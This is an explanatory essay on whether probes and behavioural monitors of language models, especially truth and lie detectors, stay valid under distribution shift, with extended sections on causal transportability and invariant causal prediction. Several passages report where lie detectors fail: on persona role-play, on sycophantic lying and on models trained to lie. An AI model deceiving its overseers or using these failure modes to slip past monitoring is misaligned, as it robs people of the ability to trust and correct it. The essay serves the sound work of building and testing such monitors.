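# Which Interpretability Signals Remain Valid When the Deployment Distribution Shifts

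## Signals, environments and what it means for a signal to stay valid

An interpretability signal is a measurement of a language model's internal state that developers use to predict something about the model, such as whether its answer is wrong or whether it is lying. Developers also make predictions from behaviour alone, using the text a model reads and writes and the probabilities it gives to words. They fit both kinds of signal on collected data, but the signals must then work on whatever users send. Any difference between the collected data and what users send is a distribution shift.

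In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and fitted a small classifier to the model's internal state at each of its 32 layers. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case (here, a true statement) scores above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. By layer 4 the classifier was almost perfect on fresh statements of the same form. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was about 0, which means the classifier still separated true statements from false ones but scored the false ones higher.

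This may happen because an early layer carries a feature that tracks whether a city and a country belong together. That feature matches truth on plain statements, but adding "not" reverses the relationship. Poulis and colleagues measured something close to this. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, against about 10 per cent for a direction that ignores negation. In the middle layers, the direction that ignores negation explained more, and the failure disappeared. Adding more plain statements to the test set, however many, would not have exposed the failure.

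Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reported that an early truth classifier averaged 71 to 83 per cent accuracy on topics absent from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on a larger model and found that its accuracy fell from 83 per cent on scientific facts to 41 per cent on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, addressed this with a classifier that handles negation and reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, proposed that whether a classifier also works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the classifier.

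### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes a token's list from its current values and the lists of the tokens before it. An activation is the list, or vector, at a given layer and token position. In the Llama model above, it has 4,096 entries. Researchers usually read the activation at a statement's last token because it can draw on everything that came earlier.

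A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The linear probe in the Paris experiment has this form:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and the logistic function σ converts the total into a number p between 0 and 1. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a penalty, which for each training statement is −log p if the statement is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. Confident mistakes therefore receive the largest penalties. w can also be computed without an optimiser, by subtracting the average activation of one class from the average of the other. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large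 Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares this method with logistic regression.

A developer can turn a probe into an alarm by picking a threshold and acting whenever the score exceeds it. The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average the weighted sums over all its tokens. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), an account of misuse monitoring at Google DeepMind, presents this as a large part of their appeal.

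A probe can score highly on test data even when the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random, untrained weights, and a linear readout recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Any sufficiently rich set of features will let a probe find something that works on the data at hand, so its performance on other kinds of data has to be tested separately.

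### Behavioural signals

A behavioural signal is a predictor computed from what the model reads or outputs, without using its activations. The crudest source is the text of the prompt. A text monitor is a language model or classifier that scores the transcript. It can judge a request before the model replies, or it can judge the output instead. Kramár and colleagues built their text monitors by giving Gemini models a fixed set of detection instructions. Developers can also use the output to check self-consistency, by sampling several answers and counting how many agree.

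Confidence scores use the probabilities that the model gives its own output tokens. A common one, P(True), comes from asking the model whether an answer is correct and computing

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from its probabilities for the next token. If "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.2, the score is 0.75. Another confidence score is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

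Other signals come from follow-up questions. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) describes a method that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the replies. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests a more direct version, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message. The detector ignores the answer and reads the activation at the yes-or-no token, so it is a probe that depends on a behavioural prompt.

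Neither family is clearly more accurate, even before the distribution shifts. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found that a linear probe beat token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31 AUROC and self-consistency by 0.06 to 0.11 on medical questions. The probe did no better than P(True) on the two largest of their four models.

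### What the signal is supposed to predict

A signal may predict what the model will output next (for example, whether it will refuse), whether that output is correct, or whether the model believes what it says. Labels are harder to get for each successive target. Researchers can label outputs by running the model, but they need an answer key to label correctness. No such key exists for belief, and Levinstein and Herrmann regard it as an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs at all. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence, such as written reasoning that contradicts the final answer.

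Consider a model with instructions to play a flat-earther, and a user who asks about the shape of the Earth. The output is "flat", the output is wrong, and the model presumably does not believe it. Compare an ordinary exchange about an easy fact, where the likely output, the correct output and the believed output are all the same sentence. A probe fitted only on ordinary exchanges could be tracking any of them. (Truth probes like the one in the Paris case have yet another target, whether a statement in the input is true of the world.)

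*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an exact example of this ambiguity. When the training data contain only contexts in which the model complies with its instructions, truth and the prescribed answer always coincide, so a probe that tracks the wrong one still passes validation on similar data. The only remedy is to test on cases where truth and the prescribed answer differ. This confusion also causes probes to fail in practice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), an established truth probe was close to chance when the model played personas who assert false things. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes with near-perfect scores on their own data could miss sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Suitable test cases are scarce. *Did you lie?* requires that the model verifiably believe the opposite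 of what it says, and finds that most existing models trained to lie for research do not meet this standard.

### Kinds of shift

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a prompt style, a dataset or a user group. The source is the environment or environments where developers fitted the signal, and the target is the one where they will use it. S denotes the signal and Y the outcome. The source and target can differ in more than one way, and causal graphs called selection diagrams can mark which mechanisms may differ.

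The inputs may change while the rule that links an input to its outcome stays the same. Mishra and colleagues tested this case by having a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions as textbook prose, as a patient's question, as clinical shorthand and as internet slang, with the correct answers unchanged. A probe trained on textbook prose lost about 0.10 AUROC on the other styles, a noticeable but moderate drop. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reached a more pessimistic result with typos, translations and scrambled word order. Separability degraded even when they retrained their probes on the altered text, so the decline cannot be explained by probes fitted only to the original text. On their simplest dataset, the behavioural measure P(True) started at 0.96 or better, like the probes, and fell faster.

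The base rate may change. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest answers. If half of all answers are lies, 95 per cent of its flags are correct. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, only 15 per cent are correct, even though the detector's error rates are the same. This shift is close to guaranteed because test sets tend to be balanced and deployments almost never are.

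The relation between signal and outcome may also change. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text and then used them to judge truth in *The Geometry of Truth*. The probes were accurate on Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones.

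These categories depend on what one counts as the input, which causes needless confusion. A change in the inputs can also change the relation between a signal and the property it is meant to track. In the Paris case, only the sentences changed, while English and the rule that makes a sentence true or false stayed the same. But a probe score reduces each sentence to one number, and the relation between that number and truth reversed.

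The model may also change. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same activations, but after retraining it may not. Zolfaghari found that a light form of fine-tuning changed the activations in a way that a probe could detect almost perfectly from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. In *Did you lie?*, detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the lying, but the performance of every detector that used activations or token probabilities dropped sharply when training had instilled it.

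### Grades of validity

"The probe generalises" can mean at least three things. The most demanding is that the probability of the outcome given the signal stays the same: if 80 per cent of answers scoring 0.8 were lies in the source environment, 80 per cent are lies in the target. A signal is invariant if this holds across every environment considered. A weaker meaning is that the ranking survives, so lies still tend to score above honest answers even if a given score now corresponds to a different probability of lying. A third, which matters to operators running an alarm, is that a fixed threshold keeps its error rates. They usually watch the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm.

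AUROC measures only how well scores rank lies above honest answers. Suppose honest answers score between −4 and −1 in the source and lies score between 1 and 4, so a threshold of 0 makes no mistakes. In the target, unfamiliar phrasing adds 5 to every score, so honest answers score between 1 and 4 and lies between 6 and 9. The AUROC is still 1, but the threshold of 0 now flags every honest answer as a lie.

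Real detectors often show a milder form of this. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) transferred a detector between 20 domains and found a small difference in AUROC, 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for 5 per cent false positives gave a median of 7 per cent in other domains, but 26 to 31 per cent at the high end of the range. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a linear probe's threshold for 5 per cent false positives on curated instructions and measured 12 to 20 per cent on prompts from real users, depending on the model. The curated prompts scored lower than the real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for the latter. Among the medical rewrites of Mishra and colleagues, the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style.

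A high AUROC can also be misleading without any distribution shift. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a third of harmless traffic. A detector that does well at those loose thresholds can have a high AUROC but catch little at the strict thresholds an operator can use in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues found several such detectors.

Of the three readings, invariance does not guarantee the other two. In the base-rate example, the ranking and both error rates stay the same while the probability that a flag is right falls from 95 to 15 per cent. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports what looks like the same pattern in lending. On later loans, the AUROC did not fall, but the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by almost 0.05.

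Conversely, a signal can be invariant and still perform worse in the target environment. Suppose a signal has three values, low, middling and high, and the chance of a lie at each is 1, 20 and 90 per cent in every environment. The alarm fires at middling or above. If the source's cases are split 90, 5 and 5 per cent across the three values, the false-positive rate is about 5 per cent. If the target has more borderline material, say a split of 60, 35 and 5 per cent, the false-positive rate rises to 32 per cent and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.87.

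A claim of robustness needs to name its metric. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because, they argue, monitoring is a ranking problem and no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. AUROC suits a team that reviews the top hundred transcripts each day, but it is the wrong measure for an automatic block. *Latent Undertow* (2026) instead reports accuracy at a fixed threshold on datasets left out of training, because tuning the threshold for each dataset would test the probe together with its calibrator. The distinction matters in practice because the best threshold can vary widely. For one classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. If an operator can recalibrate, the false-positive rate is easier to fix than the miss rate, since it takes only a sample of harmless traffic from the target. Checking how many real cases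 the new threshold misses requires examples of those cases, which the operator usually lacks.

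## When a finding may be carried to a new population

An operator who has no labelled cases from the target can only combine source data with assumptions about what has changed. Medical researchers are often in the same position when they run a trial in one city and want to know what the treatment would do in another, where they can observe patients but cannot experiment on them. The theory of transportability in *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives conditions under which the trial's result can be carried over. Pearl and Bareinboim complained that the existing literature mostly listed "threats", ways in which a result might fail elsewhere, and rarely stated when it would hold.

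### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that computes it from its direct causes and some unobserved noise. An intervention, written do(x), replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if everyone received x, while P(y | x) is its probability among the people observed to have x.

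The treatment with the lower recovery rate in observed data can be the better one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment B to the rest. With one choice of the example's free parameter, the youngest 40 per cent of all patients would recover on A and the youngest 30 per cent on B, so A is the better treatment overall. But in the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, because those patients are all old, while 37.5 per cent of those on B do. Age confounds the comparison because it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

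D-separation shows which variables are independent in a given graph. A path is any chain of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A node on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z.

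The rule for colliders is unusual in that conditioning on a common effect connects its causes. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one came up tails, and then learns that the first was heads, can conclude that the second was tails.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram starts from a causal graph shared by the source and target populations. The analyst adds selection nodes, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism or noise might differ between the two populations, and assumes that every other variable has the same mechanism in both. An effect is transportable if its value in the target is the same in every model that fits the diagram, the source's experiments and observations, and the target's observations.

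Write P for probabilities in the source and P* for those in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim's central result begins by deleting every arrow into the treatment, as randomisation does. If the treatment and a set Z then block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome, the Z-specific effect is the same in both populations:

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)

They call such a set S-admissible, where S stands for the selection nodes.

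In their main example the trial took place in Los Angeles and the target is New York, where people are older. Age influences both who takes the treatment and how they fare, and the only selection node points into age. The path from that node to the outcome runs through age, so age blocks it. The overall effect in New York follows in three steps:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

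= Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line splits the population by age. The second holds because the treatment does not change anyone's age, and the third uses the central result. The last line is the transport formula. Its first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and its second from New York's census.

Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in the young and 0.30 in the old. If Los Angeles is 70 per cent young, the trial's average effect is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. If New York is 40 per cent young, the effect there is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. The cities may also differ in who chooses to take the treatment, but this does not change the answer, because removing the arrows into the treatment disconnects a selection node that points only into it.

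Demographers have reweighted in this way for more than a century. The diagram adds a test of when reweighting is correct, and a variable that looks suitable can fail it. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers have only each patient's fluency in the language, which rises with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. Suppose also that both cities are 70 per cent young, so the true effect is 0.16 in each, and that New Yorkers are more fluent only because they learn the language earlier. In Los Angeles, 20 per cent of the young and 90 per cent of the old are fluent, which makes the effect 0.23 among fluent patients and 0.11 among the others. In New York, 83 per cent of people are fluent. Reweighting by fluency therefore gives 0.21, but the right answer is the unadjusted 0.16.

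If New Yorkers were more fluent because they were older, the unadjusted figure would be wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using only records of treatment, outcome and fluency, however many patients the records cover. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim argue that statistics alone cannot establish transportability without causal knowledge.

The weights also change when Z lies between treatment and outcome, as cholesterol does between a drug and heart disease. If the cities differ in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the correct weights are P*(z | x), the distribution of cholesterol levels among people in the target city who receive treatment x.

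### When no reweighting helps

If New York's hospitals provide worse aftercare, the mechanism that produces the outcome differs between the two cities. The diagram then has a direct arrow from a selection node to the outcome, which no set of other variables can block. The effect in New York might be 0.05 in the young and 0.10 in the old, or 0.08 overall. Reweighting the Los Angeles effects always gives a number between 0.10 and 0.30, so it cannot produce 0.08.

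The researchers then need outcomes from New York itself. If no unrecorded variable influences both treatment and outcome, they can compute the effect from New York's ordinary records without the trial.

A hidden common cause of the treatment and the outcome can prevent a finding from being carried to a new population. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) identified the simplest graph in which transport is impossible. In this graph, a treatment affects an outcome, a hidden variable influences both, and a selection node points into the outcome. They proved the impossibility by constructing two models that match on all the available data but give different effects of the treatment in the new population.

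In both models, half of the patients in each city carry a hidden trait, and carriers take the treatment while everyone else declines it. In the source city, only untreated carriers and treated non-carriers recover, so the records show no recoveries, while a trial shows that half recover in either arm. The models differ only in the target city. In the first, only treated carriers and untreated non-carriers recover there, and in the second, everyone does. Because target patients choose their own treatment, everyone in the target records recovers under either model, and more data of the same kinds could not distinguish the two. But if the target city treated everyone, half would recover in the first model and all would recover in the second.

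Bareinboim and Pearl also gave an algorithm that determines whether an effect is transportable under any given selection diagram. It divides the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden common causes. For each group, it first tries to reuse the source experiment, then tries to compute the answer from target observations. They proved that both attempts fail for some group only when the effect is not transportable. When a hidden cause and a changed mechanism both affect an intermediate variable, transport can fail even if the outcome's mechanism is the same in both populations.

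Combining studies can answer a question about a target population that no single study could. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) objected to the usual practice of taking a weighted average of studies, which he called "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposed assembling the target effect from parts, taking from each study only what it shares with the target population.

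### From effects to predictions

A monitor's developer wants a prediction that stays valid, not an estimate of a treatment's effect. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses selection diagrams for this purpose. In its example, a hospital predicts lung cancer from whether a patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin, so the diagram has a selection node pointing to aspirin.

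An ordinary classifier learns that aspirin users have more cancer, but this may not hold at a hospital with a different prescribing policy. Aspirin is a collider between smoking and hospital policy, and chest pain is a descendant of aspirin, so conditioning on either one connects cancer to policy. The only safe option is to drop both features and predict the base rate of cancer.

Their method, graph surgery, keeps both features and removes the unstable mechanism. It predicts as though someone had set each patient's aspirin use by hand to the value on record:

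P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The prescribing policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing it cannot alter the prediction. Suppose 5 per cent of patients have cancer. Among those on aspirin, 40 per cent of cancer patients and 5 per cent of the others have chest pain. Off aspirin, the figures are 80 and 20 per cent. A patient with chest pain then has about a 30 per cent chance of cancer if on aspirin and 17 per cent if not. Aspirin still affects how strongly chest pain indicates cancer, but aspirin no longer serves as evidence of smoking.

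Surgery can also work when the outcome's own mechanism changes, even though no subset of features is stable in that case. In the cancer example, it then discards the base rate and predicts from P(pain | cancer, aspirin) alone. Hidden variables sometimes make the required quantity impossible to compute from source data, so the algorithm searches over the versions that can be computed and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out source data.

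A stable predictor can be less accurate than an unstable one when the shift is small. In simulations based on the cancer graph, ordinary regression had the lowest error in and near the ten source environments, but its error grew quickly further away, while the surgery estimator's stayed low. A developer who expects small shifts may reasonably prefer the unstable predictor.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Subbaswamy and colleagues used their own proposed diagram to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. For the methods that needed several environments, they left the test season out of the source data. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two. The diagram may have been wrong, or the seasons may have differed too little for stability to help.

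Predictors often combine many features into one quantity, which may not transport even when the features do. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) defines a representation as any function of the features. A representation is transportable if, for each of its values, every model that fits the diagram and the source data gives the same probability of the label in the target population.

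In their example, only the inputs shift, and the features are replaced by a count of how many are present. With two features, the label might have probability 0.9 when only the first is present and 0.2 when only the second is. A count of one could then mean a probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on how common each case is in the target population.

A feature can be useful without causing the outcome, provided the mechanism that produces it stays the same. For this reason, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also reject the common advice to keep only features that cause the outcome.

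### Bounds when exact transport fails

Often the data and the diagram do not determine a classifier's error in the target, but they may still limit it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) compute the largest error that a classifier could have in any target compatible with the data and the diagram.

One of their simulations shows why a bound is useful and why causes are not always the best predictors. A yes-or-no outcome depends on ten causes and on hidden noise that flips it 20% of the time. One variable tracks that noise almost perfectly in the two sources but is useless in the target. Another is an effect of the outcome and matches it 90% of the time.

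| Features the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and the record of the noise | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of the outcome only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A developer choosing by source accuracy would pick the first classifier. A developer who trusted only causal features would pick the second, which is stable but makes five times as many errors in the target as the third. When Jalaldoust and colleagues searched for the worst compatible target, the first classifier's error rose to 90 per cent, while the other two had roughly the same error as in the sources.

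The search covers complete causal models, one per environment. Each source model must reproduce its own data, and any two models must share a mechanism unless a selection node in the diagram marks a difference. Among the models that meet these constraints, an optimiser looks for the target in which the classifier does worst. For a few discrete variables, a finite set of parameters covers every possibility. For images, neural networks represent the mechanisms, and models share a mechanism by sharing weights. With enough data the bound is tight, so no smaller bound would be safe under the same assumptions.

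Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested their method on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell digits of five or more from smaller ones. Colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in one source and 80 per cent in the other, and the diagram allowed this relation to change in the target. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95 per cent. A method that looks for relations shared by the sources had a worst-case error of 65 per cent, still worse than guessing. Their method, which repeatedly trains a classifier against the worst target found so far, had a worst-case error of about 25 per cent, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because only their method had the diagram, which marks colour as unreliable.

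Later work extends the bounds to other settings. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses them to rule out actions that cannot be the best in the target population before a learner tries them. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) applies partial transportability to a neural network's frozen representation.

### Where the diagram comes from

All these results depend on a diagram that somebody has to supply. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting before proposing a more general one. In the standard setting, source and target have the same variables and the same graph, and the analyst knows which mechanisms may have changed. In most practical problems, nobody knows all of that. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than a causal graph of one population.

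They reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere already relies on such assumptions, and that a diagram makes them explicit enough to dispute. They remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". This justifies drawing the diagram, but it doesn't show that the diagram is correct. In the aftercare example, an analyst who left out one arrow would report an effect of 0.22 when the truth was 0.08, and could not detect the error from the formula. Data can refute some diagrams, since each one implies independences that an analyst can check. But two diagrams can fit the same records and still require different answers, as in the fluency example.

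An analyst who is unsure whether a selection node is needed should add it, because a missing node can lead to a confident wrong answer, while an unnecessary one leads only to a wider bound or no answer.

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, replace the diagram with a test. They assume a randomised trial in the source and ordinary records, including outcomes, in the target. They then look for a set of covariates that blocks the influence of the selection nodes on the outcome and also removes all confounding between treatment and outcome. For such a set,

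P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

The analyst can compare the two sides because the left comes from the trial and the right from the target's records. If they agree, that is evidence that the covariate set is valid, assuming two biases have not cancelled by chance. The algorithm adds or removes one covariate at a time and scores each set by how well the target's records predict the trial's results. It returns no estimate if the best set is too unlikely to be valid.

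The test can miss changes that affect few people. Lelova and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment on about 64,000 customers and altered the target outcomes so that no set of covariates was valid. When the largest alteration affected 29 per cent of customers, the test rejected the full set in all 20 runs, even with 50 trial participants. When it affected 15 per cent, the test rejected the full set in only 10 of 20 runs with 1,000 participants, while a rival test with a strict tolerance rejected it in all 20.

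The method is also more cautious than it would need to be if the diagram were known. It returns nothing when a hidden variable confounds treatment and outcome in the target, even though the trial's result may still carry over. It also does not recover the missing diagram, which Lelova and colleagues say cannot be identified from data.

A developer with several labelled source datasets but no trial can instead check whether a representation's relation to the label is the same in every source environment. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim proved that this is the criterion for whether the representation will transport when no graph is available.

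## How to find stable predictors from several environments

Invariant causal prediction is a systematic way to find features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every source environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen designed it to discover an outcome's direct causes (*Causal inference using invariant prediction*, 2015), but its central test is whether that relation is stable across environments.

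### The invariance assumption

The method assumes that some set of features S* satisfies

Y = g(X_S*, ε)

where X_S* stands for the values of those features and ε is noise that is independent of them. The function g and the distribution of ε must be the same in every environment, while the features themselves may follow any distribution. Equivalently, the probability of each outcome given X_S* is the same everywhere.

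An outcome's direct causes meet this condition as long as no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome. Indirect causes, or an incomplete list of direct ones, may not meet it. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that causes give stable relations. The newer idea is to infer causes from stability in the data.

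### Testing every subset

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the candidate features, including the empty one, and test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments, at a chosen significance level such as 5 per cent.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that appear in every subset kept.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for linear relations. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

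Suppose the outcome is the level of a river, and the candidate features are rainfall and the reading of a cheap gauge in the water. The level equals rainfall plus noise of variance 1, and the gauge shows the level plus an error of variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in one valley and 4 in another. With unlimited data, the four subsets give these results:

| Features used | Best weights, valley 1 | Best weights, valley 2 | Error variance, valley 1 | Error variance, valley 2 | Kept? |
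|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Gauge | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | No |
| Rainfall and gauge | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The method returns rainfall, the only feature that both kept subsets share.

The last row shows that an invariant set need not be causal. The gauge reading is an effect of the river's level, yet the pair passes the test because the two valleys have equally good gauges. The pair also predicts better than rainfall alone. Suppose a third valley has a worse gauge, with an error variance of 4. The equal weights are wrong there, and the pair's error variance rises to 1.25, compared with 1 for rainfall alone. If the third valley had been among the sources, the test would have rejected the pair.

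The intersection correctly identifies the causes of the level, but it discards a predictor that would stay valid wherever the gauge is equally accurate.

### The guarantee, and why the answer may be empty

Write Ŝ for the set that the method returns and α for the significance level. Peters and colleagues prove that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 5 per cent, the result contains only direct causes with probability at least 95 per cent. A valid test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. If S* passes, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. Errors in testing the other subsets do not affect this guarantee, so the method needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

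In simulations of 100 settings, the method kept its rate of false selections at or below 5 per cent, while every competing method reached 40 per cent or more in at least one setting. But it was the best at recovering the full set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that uses non-Gaussian noise.

Peters and colleagues also applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using measurements from normal yeast and from strains with one gene deleted. They could check eight of the resulting cause-and-effect pairs against deletions held out of the analysis, and six were correct. Random guessing would have been right about 9 per cent of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight right.

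The method often returns an empty set. If all the data come from one environment, the empty subset passes automatically because there is no second distribution to compare with the first, so the intersection of the passing subsets is empty. An empty result is cautious rather than wrong, since it neither identifies any feature as a cause nor rules any out. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set of causes the method identifies but never shrink it.

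Near-duplicate features can also make the answer empty. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) studied national fertility rates with continents as environments, and its nine candidate features included both infant mortality and under-five mortality. If one passing subset contains only the first and another only the second, the intersection contains neither. The paper therefore also reports groups of features in which at least one must be a cause.

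Even when the method identifies some features, many possible predictors can remain. Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and looked for features that predict who gets a degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of 13 features, 1,565 passed the stability test, meaning the data gave no reason to reject them as unstable. Only two features, a pupil's test score and having a father without a degree, had an effect clearly different from zero. Models using the 1,565 subsets could still make different predictions for pupils in a new environment.

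### What breaks it

**Some environments act on the outcome.** For example, a dam in one valley changes the level that the same rainfall produces. Given enough data, the test then normally rejects every subset of predictors, and the method returns nothing. If only a few environments act on the outcome, Peters and colleagues suggest a looser test that accepts a subset if it is invariant across all but a stated number of environments.

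How a developer divides the data can cause the same problem. The developer can split records by something that precedes the outcome, such as a pupil's distance from a college, but not by a consequence of the outcome. If the outcome is a river's level, for example, sorting records by whether residents later reported a flood would put high levels in one group and low levels in the other, even on days with the same rainfall.

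**Hidden common causes.** Suppose exercise affects weight, weight affects blood pressure, and unrecorded diet affects both weight and blood pressure. The environments differ only in how much people exercise. Weight is the only recorded direct cause of blood pressure, but it fails the test by itself. It is a collider between exercise and diet, so conditioning on it links the environment to blood pressure through diet. Exercise passes alone and together with weight, so the method returns exercise, an indirect cause.

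Peters and colleagues prove that every returned feature is still a direct or indirect cause, given unlimited data with no independences beyond those the graph implies. They also describe a version that allows hidden common causes, provided the environments do not affect them. In general, its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

A linear test can reject a true cause whose relation to the outcome is nonlinear, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the outcome is the square of its cause plus noise, and the cause is spread evenly around 1 in one environment and around 3 in another. The best-fitting line has a slope of 2 in the first and 6 in the second, so the test rejects the cause. Flexible tests exist, but Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that no useful test is known to control its error rate in the fully general case. In their simulations, the most dependable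 approach was to fit one flexible model to the pooled data and compare its errors across environments. The causes became hard to detect when there were more than two.

Environments that are too alike may not reveal which predictor is the true cause. In *Lower Bounds on the Error Probability for Invariant Causal Prediction*, Goddard, Xiang and Soloveychik (2022) examined a simplified problem in which a procedure must pick the one true cause from several candidates. With three candidates and identical environments, the procedure was wrong two times in three, no better than guessing, however much data it had. When the environments differed even slightly, more data reduced the error.

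Environments that differ by design may still not reveal the causes of an outcome. Peters and colleagues construct a case where two causes offset each other so exactly that fixing either one at zero leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. The empty subset of predictors therefore passes the invariance test, even though an experimenter has intervened on both causes.

### From named features to learned representations

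Searching all subsets is practical only for short lists of features. Ten named features have 1,024 subsets, while the 4,096 entries of a Llama activation have 2^4096 subsets, a number with 1,234 digits. Peters and colleagues reduced the yeast problem by preselecting ten candidate genes for each target and testing subsets of at most three, but this works only if the preselection keeps the true causes.

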